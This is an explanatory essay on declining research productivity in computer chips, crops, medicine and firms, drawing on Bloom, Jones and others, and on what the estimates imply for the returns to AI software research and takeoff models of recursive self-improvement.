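# Ideas getting harder to find: what research productivity in chips, crops and medicine says about the returns to AI software research

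## Research effort, research productivity and why AI forecasters care about them

In growth economics, research productivity is the percentage improvement in a technology that one unit of research effort yields. Economists have measured it in computer chips, crop yields, medicine and the United States economy as a whole, and in nearly every case it had fallen over several decades while the amount of research rose. AI forecasters adopted the concept because AI systems have begun to do part of the research that improves AI. If these systems come to do most of it, the amount of research will grow as they improve, but each unit of research may yield less as the easier improvements run out. The speed of AI progress would then depend on which effect is larger.

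### Growth as research productivity times research effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an accounting identity:

growth rate of a technology = research productivity × research effort

Suppose that 100 researchers work on a type of battery and its capacity rises by 5 percent a year. Research productivity is then 0.05 percentage points per researcher. Thirty years later, 400 researchers work on the battery, and capacity has kept rising by 5 percent a year. Research productivity has fallen to 0.0125 percentage points per researcher, a quarter of what it was, but you could not see this from data on battery capacity alone.

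The identity is true by definition, since research productivity is growth divided by effort. But claims about how research productivity changes over time can be wrong, particularly the claim that it stays constant.

Research effort, written S, is usually measured by converting spending into a number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues divide spending on research and development by the average wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of "effective researchers" the money could have hired. This measure counts laboratories' spending on equipment and materials, and it gives less weight to less able recruits if employers pay them less. It also corrects for rising wages. Wages rise as technology advances, so a team of fixed size costs more every year, and progress per dollar would fall even if progress per researcher held steady.

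Measuring the other side of the identity requires a unit for ideas, and there is no obvious one. Bloom and colleagues follow a convention from growth theory and treat an idea as a proportional improvement. A wheat variety that lifts yields from 20 to 22 bushels an acre counts as much as a later one that lifts them from 50 to 55, because both add 10 percent, even though the second adds more than twice as much grain. Under this convention, a constant flow of ideas produces exponential growth.

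Patent statistics give the convention some support. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, tried to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States both stayed roughly constant over four decades in which research employment grew sixfold. An earlier working paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, gives the underlying interpretation that a patented invention is typically a percentage improvement on the technique in use, and that such inventions become harder to discover as techniques get better. Firms keep paying for more research anyway, because a larger economy makes each patent more valuable.

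What "harder to find" means depends on the unit. If each researcher today adds as many bushels as a researcher did fifty years ago, research productivity has still fallen, because the same number of bushels is a smaller percentage of today's yield. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

### The idea production function

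An idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from research effort and the level of technology already reached. The usual form goes back to Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

dA/dt = c · S^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, such as bushels per acre or transistors per chip, and dA/dt is how much it rises per unit of time. S is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the scale. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c · S^λ · A^(−β). Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) use this form of the equation in *Estimating Idea Production* and call it the Jones law of motion. Much of the debate about AI concerns the two exponents, λ and β.

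λ (lambda) is the duplication exponent. It describes what happens when more people work on a problem at the same moment. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort gives only about 1.4 times the progress, because teams make the same discovery independently or get in each other's way. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

β (beta) is the diminishing-returns exponent. It describes how the yield of a given effort changes as the technology advances. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate that a fixed team can achieve by 2^β. If β is 1, the growth rate halves with every doubling; if β is 0.5, it falls by about 30 percent. The same rule applies to waiting times: with a fixed number of researchers, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. A team that needed ten years for its first doubling would need twenty for the next and forty for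 the one after that, if β is 1.

Many papers write φ (phi) in place of 1−β. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains that the two versions are equivalent, but φ emphasizes absolute gains and β emphasizes percentage gains. When φ is positive, past discoveries help researchers make new ones. If β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries help in this way, but research productivity still falls.

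| Value of β | Units of improvement a fixed team adds per year, as A rises | Percentage growth a fixed team achieves, as A rises |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Rise faster than A | Rises |
| 0 | Rise in proportion to A | Stays constant |
| Between 0 and 1 | Rise more slowly than A | Falls |
| 1 | Stay constant | Falls |
| Above 1 | Fall | Falls |

The two exponents are hard to tell apart in historical data. Where effort and technology have risen together, a decline in research productivity could come from β above 0, λ below 1, or both. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main calculations for several reasons. Dividing by the wage already allows for the hiring of less able researchers. Duplication is likely to be worse when a field doubles its staff within a year than when it grows gradually over decades. Economists have not agreed on a value for λ, and Michael Kremer considered one above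 1 on the ground that researchers benefit from one another's company. Bloom and colleagues also argue that λ affects the size of the measured decline more than its direction. This argument supports their aim of showing that there is a decline, but forecasting growth from the equation requires knowing its size as well.

### Constant or falling research productivity

Growth theorists disagreed about β long before anyone applied it to AI. Paul Romer modeled constant research productivity in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). In his model, A is the number of designs for new capital goods, and any researcher can use every earlier design, because one person's use of an idea does not stop another from using it. An engineer today is more productive than an equally educated engineer of a century ago because she can use a hundred years of solved design problems. Romer assumed that this advantage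 grows exactly in proportion to the stock of designs. In the notation above, β is 0 and λ is 1.

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model has the same property. In it, technology climbs a "quality ladder". Each innovation is one rung and raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and the number of innovations per year is proportional to the number of researchers.

In both models a fixed number of researchers sustains exponential growth for ever. A government that permanently enlarges the research workforce, say with a subsidy, permanently raises the growth rate. This made the assumption attractive to economists interested in policy. But Romer wrote that unbounded growth "is more like an assumption than a result of the model", and that only evidence could show whether research opportunities were running out. He chose β = 0 partly because it made the mathematics easier and partly because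 he saw no sign in recent history that opportunities were shrinking.

If growth is proportional to research effort, a country that doubles its researchers should double its growth rate, and steady population growth should make incomes grow faster and faster. Romer held the population fixed, so growth did not accelerate in his model. Jones pointed out in 1995 that these predictions conflict with the record of the industrialised countries, and he modified Romer's equation to fit that record, in effect by letting β be greater than 0.

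Others gave reasons why β might be positive. In Kortum's model, researchers look for better production techniques by drawing at random from a range of possible ones. A draw is useful only if it beats the best technique so far, so each improvement takes more draws as the best technique gets better. In 1998, Paul Segerstrom kept the quality ladder but made each rung harder to reach than the last.

In these falling-productivity theories, which economists call semi-endogenous, a fixed number of researchers still makes progress, but the growth rate falls towards zero. A permanent research subsidy speeds up growth for a time and leaves the country richer than it would have been, but doesn't change the long-run growth rate. Jones (1998) shows in *Growth* that exponential growth can continue only if research effort keeps growing, which in the end requires a growing population.

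Several economists, among them Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and Howitt, tried to defend constant research productivity in the late 1990s. They suggested that a larger economy makes more kinds of product. Researchers spread out over more product lines, so the number working on each line and the growth rate stay the same even as total research effort multiplies. National statistics would then show a fall in research productivity that had not occurred in any single line of research. Jones objected that this works only if the number of products grows exactly in step with the population. If products multiply more slowly, growth accelerates as in the earlier models. If they multiply faster, the number of researchers per product shrinks and improvement within each product line gradually stops. Bloom and colleagues nonetheless went beyond national statistics because of the product-line argument, and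 studied single technologies such as computer chips and corn.

### Balanced growth

Balanced growth is a state in which technology and research effort each grow at a constant percentage rate. In the idea production function, rising effort pushes the growth rate up through S^λ, and advancing technology pulls it down through A^(−β). The growth rate holds steady only when the two cancel, that is, when

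λ × (growth rate of S) = β × (growth rate of A)

If λ is 1, β is 2 and research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 2 percent a year. A technology can therefore grow steadily while research productivity falls, as long as research effort grows fast enough to make up for it. This means steady growth is not evidence that research productivity is constant.

When β is positive, growth moves back towards the balanced rate after a disturbance. A burst of extra research advances the technology quickly, the advance lowers research productivity, and growth slows again. This can take a long time, and takes longer when β is smaller. In an example from Jones, growth starts at 2 percent a year, the balanced rate is 1 percent, and a fixed share of the population works in research. Growth moves halfway back in about 14 years if β is 3, and in about 41 years if β is 1. More research can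 therefore raise growth for decades, even though in this theory it has no effect on long-run growth.

### When AI systems do the research

Applying this to AI requires a measure of the technology's level, usually algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the inverse of the computing power required to train a system to a given level of capability. If better methods let a developer reach last year's performance with half the computing power, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Erdil and colleagues apply the concept to other software too, such as the chess program Stockfish, which has needed less and less computing power over the years to play at the same strength. Like crop yields, algorithmic efficiency can stand for A in the idea production function, with the people who develop AI software as S.

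As long as the researchers are human, AI software resembles the other fields in that the size of its research workforce depends on budgets, wages and the supply of talent. A better algorithm does not by itself produce more researchers. With a fixed workforce, progress would accelerate only if β were negative.

AI systems that do research change this, because research effort then grows with the technology. Suppose a company's computers can run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers. If the company doubles the efficiency of its software, and the gain applies to running the systems as well as training them, the same computers can run the equivalent of 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. This loop operates alongside the older effect of A on its own growth, which β measures.

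In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine that could design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that this does not follow if improvements become harder to find quickly enough. In the example with 2,000 AI researchers, and with λ equal to 1, progress speeds up if the doubling of efficiency has cut research productivity by less than half, and slows down if it has cut it by more than half. In this simple setting, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the ratio of λ to β, known as the returns to research. Research effort may also fail to keep pace with the software, for instance if AI researchers cannot get enough experimental compute, the computing power for their experiments.

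A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI improves once AI does much or all of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues name Tom Davidson's 2023 framework as an early formal example. Anyone who builds such a model must choose a value of β for AI software, and lowering that value, with everything else unchanged, can change the forecast from fading progress to accelerating progress.

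## How the decline was measured in chips, crops, medicine and firms

To find out whether research productivity has fallen in a field, an economist needs the technology's growth rate and the research effort behind it over the same decades. Bloom and colleagues assembled both for computer chips, four crops, new medicines, cancer, heart disease, samples of American firms and the United States economy as a whole. They circulated the study as a working paper in 2017, and the *American Economic Review* published a revised version in 2020. The figures below come from the published version, except those for cancer and heart disease and the alternative counts of chip research, which come from the working paper.

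### Converting money into researchers

Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the skilled wage so that rising pay does not count as extra research. But laboratories also buy equipment, whose price need not follow wages, so it is not obvious that the wage is the right divisor for a whole research budget. The justification comes from what economists call the "lab equipment" model, in which goods as well as people go into research. New technology is then proportional to real research spending, R:

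dA/dt = α · R

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of α · R/A. Even with α constant, spending has to rise in proportion to A to keep growth constant. In this model wages also rise in proportion to A, so R/A moves in step with spending divided by the wage. If constant research effort produces constant growth, as Romer assumed, spending divided by the wage stays flat while growth stays flat. Spending corrected only for inflation would still rise, and research productivity would appear to fall when it had not. *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) uses the same model to apply the method to Germany and China.

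For the United States, the wage is the average income of men with at least four years of college. Dividing by it removes the general rise in graduates' pay, but not any additional rise in scientists' pay. If research budgets grow faster than the supply of scientists, employers bid up scientists' pay, and part of that increase is counted as extra researchers. Boeing and Hünermund raise this supply problem in a later essay, *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?* (OECD, 2023). They cite the economist Austan Goolsbee, who argued in 1998 that government research spending mainly benefits scientists and engineers through higher pay. The resulting overcount could be important where measured research effort has risen by half, but it is unlikely to explain a tenfold or twentyfold increase.

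Bloom and colleagues report each decline as an average annual rate and as a half-life, the time research productivity takes to halve. The half-life in years is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage decline, so productivity falling 7 percent a year halves about every ten years.

### Why national totals were not enough

Research productivity can appear to fall in national totals merely because a larger economy spreads its researchers over more products. A case study avoids this problem by following a single product line, but it can miss researchers moving to newer technologies where progress is easy. If progress in an old technology becomes difficult just as they move, a steep decline in research productivity in corn breeding may be weak evidence of a decline across the economy. Data on whole firms help capture such moves, since a firm can abandon old products and take up new ones.

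Bloom and colleagues chose their cases largely according to which records were available. They also considered the internal combustion engine, the speed of air travel, solar panels, the price of artificial light and the sequencing of the human genome. Good measures of progress exist for all of these, but the researchers could not find matching figures for research effort. The reported cases are therefore not a random sample of technologies, although the records an industry keeps have no obvious connection with whether its research productivity is falling.

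### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of about 35 percent a year, a rate that held roughly steady from 1971, when Intel sold its first microprocessor, to 2014. Research effort grew about 18-fold over the same period without raising the growth rate, so research productivity must have fallen to about one eighteenth of its 1971 level. It declined by 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years.

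The 18-fold figure depends on whose research one counts. Bloom and colleagues collected the R&D spending of Intel, Fairchild, National Semiconductor, Texas Instruments, Motorola and more than two dozen other chipmakers and suppliers of chipmaking equipment. Several of these companies also made radios, telephones or computers. For those companies, the researchers used the share of patents that were for semiconductors to estimate how much of the research concerned chips.

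Other reasonable ways of measuring chip research give different results. Under a narrower definition, research effort rises only 8-fold, and research productivity falls by 4.8 percent a year. Giving less weight to conglomerates makes the rise in effort 11-fold under the narrow definition and 26-fold under the broad one. Counting only Intel makes it 347-fold, and counting Intel and its rival AMD makes it 352-fold, which means research productivity falls by 13.6 percent a year.

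The two highest figures reflect Intel's growth more than the chip industry's. Intel opened in 1968, and its research budget was still tiny in 1971, when most of the industry's research took place at older companies such as Fairchild, Texas Instruments and Motorola. Intel then overtook them, so its budget grew much faster than the industry's. An industry-wide count is a better measure of how much research Moore's law required because it includes companies that were large at the start and later shrank or closed. The industry-wide counts all show a large decline in research productivity, ranging from a factor of 8 to a factor of 26, or from 4.8 to 7.6 percent a year.

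Economists also measure progress in chips by total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given combination of labor, equipment and materials. It reflects both how cheaply the industry makes chips of a given quality and how many transistors it fits on them. When research output is measured by the growth of total factor productivity in the semiconductor industry, research productivity fell by 5.6 percent a year between 1975 and 2011, close to the rate for transistor density.

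### Crops

For crops, Bloom and colleagues measured the level of technology by the average yield per acre of American farmland. They studied corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, whose yields roughly doubled on average between 1960 and 2015. They smoothed the yields before calculating growth because harvests vary with the weather.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures crop research effort using two definitions, both of which cover public and private spending. The narrow definition includes only work on the plants themselves, such as crossbreeding and genetic modification. The broad definition adds research on protecting and maintaining crops, such as new herbicides and insecticides. Between 1969 and 2009, narrowly defined effort grew about 23-fold each for corn and soybeans, 11-fold for cotton and 6-fold for wheat. Broadly defined effort grew about 5-fold for corn, 7-fold for soybeans,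 1.7-fold for cotton and 2-fold for wheat. The broad totals grew less because crop protection research was already large in 1969 and expanded more slowly than plant breeding.

Research productivity fell fastest for corn, by 9.9 percent a year under the narrow definition and 6.2 percent under the broad one. Growth in corn yields slowed by more than half while research effort multiplied, and both changes lowered research productivity. Soybean yield growth picked up a little, but research effort rose so much more that research productivity fell by 7.3 percent a year under the narrow definition and 4.4 percent under the broad one. For wheat, the declines were 6.1 and 3.3 percent a year.

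Cotton is the exception. Its yields grew almost three times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning. Breeding research increased by a larger factor, so research productivity under the narrow definition fell by 3.4 percent a year. Research effort under the broad definition less than doubled, so productivity rose by 1.3 percent a year. Which result is more informative depends on where the higher yields came from. If much of the gain came from better protection against insects and weeds, the narrow definition leaves out research that contributed to it.

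Yields can also rise because farmers use more fertilizer or water, which may have nothing to do with research. Total factor productivity reduces this problem by subtracting the contribution of such inputs. By this measure, research productivity for American agriculture as a whole fell by 3.7 percent a year between 1970 and 2007, counting only research in the United States. It fell by 5.5 percent a year between 1980 and 2010, counting research worldwide on the assumption that American farmers benefit from discoveries made abroad.

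### New drugs

Researchers most often measure the output of medical research by the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year, because medicine has no single quantity comparable to yield per acre. They usually count only "new molecular entities", drugs whose active ingredients the agency has not approved before.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), by the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and three co-authors. They found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, according to the summary in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. They named the pattern Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell put the total fall by 2010 at roughly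 a hundredfold.

Bloom and colleagues found a slower decline. Between 1970 and 2015, research effort in the drug industry rose about 9-fold. Research productivity fell to one eleventh of its starting level by 2007, then rose to about one fifth by 2015 as drug approvals recovered. Over the whole period, that is a decline of 3.5 percent a year, or a halving every twenty years. The difference from Scannell's nine-year halving time comes partly from the dates, since his series starts earlier and stops before most of the recovery. It also arises because Scannell and his co-authors corrected spending for inflation rather than for skilled wages, so their figure includes the rising cost of employing a scientist. That cost matters to drug companies and investors, but it does not belong in a measure of how much each researcher achieves.

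More recent evidence makes the trend after 2010 less certain. In *Counting Clinical Trials*, Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024) point out that independent data on drug companies' research spending are scarce, and that the standard figures come from the industry's own trade association. Spending can instead be estimated by multiplying the number of clinical trials, which test treatments on people, by the average cost of a trial, so they set out to count the trials.

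Existing databases were unsuitable because many trials are missing from the official registries, companies have added old trials years after they took place, and some registered studies are not trials. Published papers are a more consistent source, but there are millions of them. Durvasula and colleagues labeled about 3,000 papers by hand, used them to test instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4, and had GPT-4 label 64,000 more. They then trained smaller language models on those labels and ran the models on 1.8 million papers published since 2010. In their preferred sample, about 82% of the papers the models select are trials of medicines.

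The models found about 152,000 trials published between 2010 and 2022, and the number per year barely changed. Other researchers estimated that the cost of clinical trials was also roughly constant between 2000 and 2018. Approvals of new drugs had shown no clear trend since 1990, apart from an increase in 2020 and 2021. Durvasula and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule out stable research productivity since 2010. This is consistent with the recovery in Bloom and colleagues' series after 2007, and does not contradict the steep decline in the preceding decades. The trial count excludes laboratory and animal studies, so it would miss any increase in research at those earlier stages.

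### Cancer and heart disease

Counting approvals gives a minor drug the same weight as one that saves many lives. Bloom and colleagues therefore also measured medical progress by the years of life saved by falling death rates. They multiplied the percentage fall in a disease's death rate by its share of all deaths and by remaining life expectancy. If a disease causes a quarter of all deaths among people who can expect to live another 30 years, and its death rate falls by 2 percent in a year, the average gain is 0.02 × 0.25 × 30, or 0.15 years of life per person.

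Figures for spending on each disease don't go back far enough, so the researchers measured effort by publications in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. They counted all papers on each disease and, separately, only those PubMed's indexers tagged as clinical trials, which are closer to treatment. Between 1975 and 2006, papers on cancer increased 3.5-fold and cancer trials 14-fold.

The measured decline depends heavily on whether research is counted in papers or trials. Years of life saved from cancer each year nearly tripled over the period, and the number of papers grew only slightly more, so research productivity per paper fell by only 0.6 percent a year, with a half-life of more than a century. Per trial, it fell by 5.1 percent a year. For breast cancer, the declines are 6.8 percent a year per paper and 10.1 percent per trial. For heart disease between 1968 and 2011, they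 are 3.9 and 7.5 percent.

Cancer research productivity also declined unevenly. It rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then dropped. In 1985, each clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one year. For breast cancer, it fell from about sixteen years to less than one. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas may become easier to find at first and harder later. Their data cannot establish that this pattern is general, but they do show that an average over several decades can conceal a period of rising productivity.

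The counts of trials are the weakest part of this evidence. Durvasula and colleagues show that PubMed's tags are unreliable because they miss some trials and include many papers that only discuss trials, such as literature reviews. Tagging practice has also changed. The number of papers with the plain tag "Clinical Trial" dropped from 19,937 in 2005 to 7,518 in 2006, apparently because indexers had switched to more specific tags. After 2010, papers that cite trials without reporting one multiplied, but the number of trials did not grow, so counting those papers as trials creates a false increase.

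This criticism does not apply directly to the cancer figures, which end in 2006, four years before the new count starts. If more and more non-trials were already being tagged as trials before 2006, the 14-fold increase in cancer trials is too high and the decline per trial too steep. Counting all papers avoids the tagging problem, but the number of papers can grow without any growth in research. Durvasula and colleagues found a large increase in articles that only summarize existing work. These figures make some decline in medical research productivity likely, particularly for breast cancer and heart disease, but its rate is much less certain than the rates for chips and crops.

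### American firms

The remaining evidence covers firms in many industries. Bloom and colleagues used Compustat, a database of publicly traded companies' accounts. For each firm, they divided average output growth over a decade by the average number of effective researchers, then compared the result with the next decade's. They measured output in four ways: sales, stock market value, employment, and sales per worker.

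Among firms with data for three decades, research productivity fell by 11.1 percent a year measured by sales, 9.2 percent by market value, 14.5 percent by employment and 4.5 percent by sales per worker. These averages give more weight to firms with more researchers. Results varied widely between firms, and in some, research productivity rose. The published version adds manufacturing firms from Census Bureau records, for which total factor productivity is available. Research productivity in those firms fell by 7.8 percent a year.

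A firm's growth is a less direct measure of technical progress than a chip's transistor count. A firm can grow by taking customers from a competitor, without any overall improvement in technology. As the OECD essay notes, this "business stealing" makes research look more productive than it is. A firm also benefits from discoveries made elsewhere, so if fewer useful ones reach it, its own research will seem to have become less productive.

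The selection of firms could also affect the measured decline. Bloom and colleagues left out any decade in which a firm shrank, assuming that something other than research had caused it. They also required several years of data in each decade. Firms often enter such a sample after unusually fast growth, which would probably slow whatever happened to their research, so the measured decline could be too steep. This may be one reason the firm-level rates of decline are mostly higher than those for chips, drugs and the economy as a whole.

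*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) covers far more firms than the earlier study, using confidential Census Bureau records of all private American businesses with employees from 1977 to 2021. The totals show the same basic pattern, with real research spending up about threefold and the growth of sales per worker roughly flat. Research productivity measured this way fell by about two thirds over four decades, or a little under 3 percent a year, noticeably slower than most of the firm-level declines in the earlier study. Using real spending rather than spending divided by wages probably exaggerates the decline, so a like-for-like comparison would show an even larger gap.

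Fort and colleagues also show that the earlier samples cover a shrinking part of American research. Compustat firms' share of patents fell from 63 to 55 percent over the period. Manufacturers' share of "breakthrough" patents, those with the greatest influence on later inventions, fell from 73 to 12 percent as invention moved to information and professional services. Patents per research dollar rose in the same data, which has led to a dispute over whether ideas themselves have become harder to find.

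### Firms in Germany and China

The measurements so far come largely from the United States, which has been the leading technological economy since the Second World War. A slowdown there might reflect the end of an unusually good period in one country. Boeing and Hünermund therefore applied the firm-level method to Germany and China, the largest research spenders in the European Union and Asia.

The German estimates come from an annual innovation survey covering 64,902 firms between 1992 and 2017, many of them small and privately owned. The method requires a firm to appear repeatedly in two consecutive decades, and only 1,121 firms did so for the sales measure. Research productivity fell by 7.8 percent a year measured by sales, 7.0 percent by employment, 2.4 percent by sales per worker and 3.7 percent by sales of new products. The average decline is 5.2 percent a year, which halves research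 productivity about every 13 years. Firms with more researchers get more weight, so large companies account for much of the average decline.

Research productivity can fall because effort rises or because growth slows, and the German figures show both. On the sales measure, effort rose by 3.8 percent a year while research productivity fell by 7.8 percent. The difference of about 4 percentage points reflects slower sales growth. On the new-product sales measure, effort rose faster than research productivity fell, so growth must have accelerated slightly. German firms' overall sales may have slowed for reasons unrelated to research, such as weaker demand, so the new-product measure is a useful check, and it also shows a decline in research productivity.

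The Chinese data cover 3,947 publicly listed companies between 2001 and 2019, of which 516 could be used for the sales measure. Research productivity fell by between 15.4 and 29.3 percent a year, depending on the measure of output. The average decline was 23.8 percent, which halves productivity every three years. Nearly all of the decline comes from growth in the number of effective researchers at these firms, which rose by more than 20 percent a year, too fast for any firm's sales growth to keep pace. The share of firms doing any research rose from 40 percent in the first decade to 91 percent in the second.

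Boeing and Hünermund warn against extrapolating the Chinese rate. Between 2010–2014 and 2015–2019, the decline was only 7.3 percent a year, much closer to the German and American figures. In the 2000s many Chinese firms were starting research from almost nothing and could grow by adopting foreign technology. Such firms could have high growth per researcher because most of the growth came from ideas that others had found. The figure for the 2010s is therefore a better guide to research near the technological frontier.

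### The United States economy since the 1930s

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of total factor productivity with national spending on research and other intellectual property, again divided by the skilled wage. Between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, research effort rose by a factor of 23. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41, because total factor productivity growth also slowed by nearly half. The decline in research productivity averages just over 5 percent a year. At that rate, the country would have to double its research effort every 13 or 14 years to keep growth constant.

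The table lists the rates. If a row has two, they correspond to the two measures of research effort named in the first column.

| Technology or sample | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Half-life in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, transistor density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Semiconductor industry, total factor productivity | 1975–2011 | −5.6% | 12 |
| Corn (narrow / broad research) | 1969–2009 | −9.9% / −6.2% | 7 / 11 |
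| Soybeans (narrow / broad) | 1969–2009 | −7.3% / −4.4% | 9 / 16 |
| Cotton (narrow / broad) | 1969–2009 | −3.4% / +1.3% | 21 / none, as it rose |
| Wheat (narrow / broad) | 1969–2009 | −6.1% / −3.3% | 11 / 21 |
| US agriculture, US research | 1970–2007 | −3.7% | 19 |
| US agriculture, worldwide research | 1980–2010 | −5.5% | 13 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| All cancers (papers / trials) | 1975–2006 | −0.6% / −5.1% | 116 / 14 |
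| Breast cancer (papers / trials) | 1975–2006 | −6.8% / −10.1% | 10 / 7 |
| Heart disease (papers / trials) | 1968–2011 | −3.9% / −7.5% | 18 / 9 |
| Listed US firms, four measures of output | Three decades | −4.5% to −14.5% | 15 to 5 |
| US manufacturing firms | 1992–2012 | −7.8% | 9 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 13–14 |
| German firms, average of four measures | 1992–2017 | −5.2% | 13 |
| Chinese listed firms, average of four measures | 2001–2019 | −23.8% | 3 |
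| Chinese listed firms, later years only | 2010–2019 | −7.3% | 9 |

These rates measure decline per year, and the technologies advanced at very different speeds. Research productivity fell at broadly similar annual rates in corn and chips, but corn yields about doubled in forty years, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than twenty times. Research productivity therefore fell far less per doubling in chips than in corn.

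## Whether the figures show that ideas are harder to find

Research productivity can fall even if good ideas are not running out. Researchers may have become less able on average, or firms may have spent more of their budgets on defending their market position against rivals. If λ is 1, the diminishing-returns exponent β is the annual percentage fall in research productivity divided by the annual percentage growth of the technology. This calculation attributes the whole fall to the technology's advance, so it overestimates β if part of the fall had another cause.

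In 2020 the science and technology blog Nintil tested whether the decline in chip research productivity depended on which firms were counted. Its author first suspected that Intel, the dominant company, had become worse at research. Intel's research budget grew 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015 and AMD's only 2.4-fold, yet AMD's processors then improved about sixfold on a standard speed test in the years to 2020, and Intel's by only 50%. The author therefore left out the chip designers and counted only the manufacturer TSMC and the suppliers of chipmaking equipment. Their research effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015.

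TSMC was young and growing fast in 1995, which exaggerates the rise, as does counting only Intel from 1971. But the author found no plausible selection of firms that gave constant research productivity, and concluded that the model behind the calculation was more open to criticism than the data.

### Errors in measuring progress

Economists usually measure technology across a whole economy by total factor productivity, which reflects more than new ideas. For instance, it rises when workers move from badly run firms to well-run ones. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) cites work by Alexey Guzey and colleagues, who found that the case for falling research productivity is sensitive to the choice of productivity measure.

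An error of this kind could change β a good deal but could hardly reduce it to zero. American research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s. If research productivity had stayed constant, as a β of zero implies, the growth rate of technology would have risen 23-fold too, for example from 1.5 percent a year to about 35 percent. Smaller errors still matter for forecasts. If research effort grows steadily by 4 percent a year and technology by 1 percent, β is 4. If economists have missed half the technical progress, the true rate is 2 percent and β is 2.

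Case studies use physical quantities instead, but these can also miss ideas. The 2025 Asterisk magazine article *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of better seeds that farmers do not buy because they have not heard of them or think them risky. Crop yields would then stagnate even though the breeders had succeeded.

Chips leave less room for this error because a transistor count measures what manufacturers can make, regardless of sales. Nintil notes that other measures of chip progress, such as the speed of a single processor core, have slowed down, so they would show a steeper fall in research productivity than transistor counts do. Help from other fields does not explain the decline because, as Bloom and colleagues point out, a materials science discovery that improves chips makes chip research look more productive than it is.

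### Additive growth

Research productivity, as defined here, stays constant only if constant effort produces constant percentage growth. Philippon argues that technology normally grows by constant amounts instead. He sets American total factor productivity at 1 in 1947 and finds that it has risen by about 0.025 a year since. That increase was 2.5 percent growth at first, but only 1.25 percent forty years later, when productivity had doubled.

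Philippon tested the idea by comparing forecasts. At each date he projected the recent trend forward, once as a constant amount (additive) and once as a constant percentage (exponential), and checked both against what happened. For the United States between 1947 and 2019, the typical error ten years ahead was 4.7 percent of average productivity for the additive forecast and 6.4 percent for the exponential one. Twenty years ahead, the errors were 6.9 and 11.2 percent. He then simulated economies in which growth was exponential. The additive forecast was more accurate by as large a margin at ten years in only about 2 percent of the simulations, or 4 percent of those in which growth happened to slow down.

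Philippon finds that the yearly increase itself jumped around 1930 in the United States, and that British records suggest earlier jumps around 1650 and 1830. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) also found support for the additive model in postwar American data. They gave each model a starting probability and revised it according to how well the model forecast. Data up to 1960 did not clearly favor either model, but by 2022 the additive model's probability was close to 100 percent. It also forecast better in most of the 23 countries they examined.

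If constant research effort adds the same amount to productivity each year, β is 1. Philippon drew this conclusion in 2023, and the 2026 paper puts β close to 1 for whole economies. But neither calculation allows for the growth of research effort. Suppose productivity rises by the same amount each year and doubles in forty years, while research effort quadruples. Each unit of effort then adds a quarter as much at the end as at the beginning, so β is 3. Bloom and colleagues measured effort growing at 4.3 percent a year. At that rate, effort rises more than fivefold in forty years, which makes β about 3.5.

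Philippon leaves out research effort because recorded research spending covers only part of all innovative work, and few figures exist from before the Second World War. β would be 1 if total innovative work, recorded and unrecorded, had hardly grown. Such slow growth is hard to believe in a country whose labor force has more than doubled since 1960.

Additive growth also fits some technologies much better than others. Corn yields doubled while their percentage growth slowed by more than half, so the number of bushels gained each year did not rise. Transistor counts doubled more than twenty times, so the yearly increase became about a million times larger, with only 18 times the research effort. Measured by these yearly gains, corn research still became less productive, but chip research became far more productive. Measuring growth in additive or percentage terms does not change β, because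 the idea production function allows for both.

### Ideas that produce less growth

Fort and colleagues divide the path from research to growth into two steps, from research spending to patents and from patents to the growth of firms. They found that patents per unit of research input increased, whereas the first step should have deteriorated if ideas had become harder to find. A 1 percent rise in a firm's research also brought at least as large a percentage rise in patents as before. In the second step, firms whose patents grew faster continued to have faster growth in labor productivity, but the average growth of firms, after allowing for their patents, declined.

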